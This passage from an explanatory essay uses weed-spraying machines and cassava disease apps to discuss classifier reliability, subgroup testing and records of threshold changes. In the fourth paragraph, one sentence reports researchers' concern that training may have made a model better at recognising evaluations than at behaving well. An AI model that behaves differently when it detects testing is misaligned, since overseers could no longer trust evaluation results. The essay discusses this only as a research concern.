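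The best models of late 2026 still make elementary visual mistakes, though not often. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and closely related questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The questions were based on ones that at least one model had already failed, so everyday error rates are probably lower.

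The top five models scored 100% when allowed four tries, so their errors came from using an ability unreliably rather than from a misplaced category boundary. Repetition can reduce such errors. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote of three tries is right 97% of the time. Voting would not correct a network that has learned to classify young beet as a weed, because it would make the same mistake on all three tries. The exam therefore shows that a good average can hide unreliable behaviour, which matters for any machine that acts thousands of times a day, but it is only weak evidence that the best models learn the wrong categories.

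Farm errors are also unusually easy to check. A grower can walk the field a few days after spraying and see which weeds are alive. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a hypothetical agent that overloads a power grid because it is wrongly confident that a region is short of electricity. Nobody could run that agent for a week and then label its mistakes. Some farm errors take longer to appear, such as root rot in cassava or seedbank growth over three seasons in Arkansas, and those are probably the better guide to AI whose mistakes appear slowly.

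Farms may also make the problem look easier than it is in two other ways. A sprayer doesn't choose which plants it encounters, while a system that searches for whatever its classifier scores highest will tend to find cases the classifier gets wrong. And a plant classifier can't tell when it is being tested, whereas OpenAI's researchers raise the possibility that their training made a model better at recognising evaluations rather than better behaved.

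The trials support the limited claim that competent labels and a high held-out score don't establish where a category boundary lies in new conditions. Systems with both have misplaced the boundary often enough that developers should expect it. The trials don't estimate how likely a highly capable system is to pursue a wrong goal.

### What to settle before a machine acts

A developer can start by testing each kind of case separately. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating in advance how a model should behave and designing tests that could prove the statement false, including separate scores for each subgroup. For a sprayer, combining three weed sizes, two positions relative to the row and two kinds of light could give 12 subgroups. If a machine misses none of $n$ weeds in a subgroup, its true miss rate is probably below about $3/n$. Sixty weeds with no misses would support a claim that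 the miss rate is below 5%, and 12 subgroups would take 720 weeds, about a tenth of the number in the See & Spray experiments. The weeds should come from several fields, since those in one field tend to share the same problems.

The developer should also train the network several times and compare the copies on each subgroup. If they agree on large weeds but disagree on seedlings, the training pictures don't determine how the network handles seedlings, and labelling more seedlings is probably the best use of money.

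A label should specify the action it is meant for. A cassava app that reports "healthy" may lead a farmer to take cuttings from a plant with a latent infection. "No symptoms seen; the plant may still be infected" would be more accurate, though less convenient. Uprooting a plant and declining to take cuttings from it call for different thresholds, so one label shouldn't trigger both. For the pigweed seedling, a usable instruction might be "In soybeans, spray pigweed of any size, including beside the row, because a plant missed now will probably be too big at the next spraying. If in doubt, spray." This instruction includes a rule, a reason and a default, though a laser weeder would need the opposite default.

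Someone should also record who may change the boundary. On a sprayer, the grower can change it by adjusting the sensitivity setting, the developer by setting a new threshold or retraining the network, and annotators by changing labels. Because Deere can change the thresholds behind its settings, a sprayer that is always set to "medium" may behave differently from one spring to the next. Deere's fee for unsprayed ground is a good reason to let growers see the thresholds, although there is no evidence that the fee has influenced them.

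A useful record of each change would give the date, the person or company responsible, the old and new thresholds or network versions, and the subgroup scores before and after. A developer could retrain without asking the grower unless a subgroup's miss rate would rise above a limit the grower has accepted. Requiring approval for every change would be a mistake, because frequent retraining is one of the better defences against new weeds. Carbon Robotics' customers, who can redefine a weed by tagging a few thumbnails, need such a record too, since a new driver may not know that last week's driver set the machine to spare clover.
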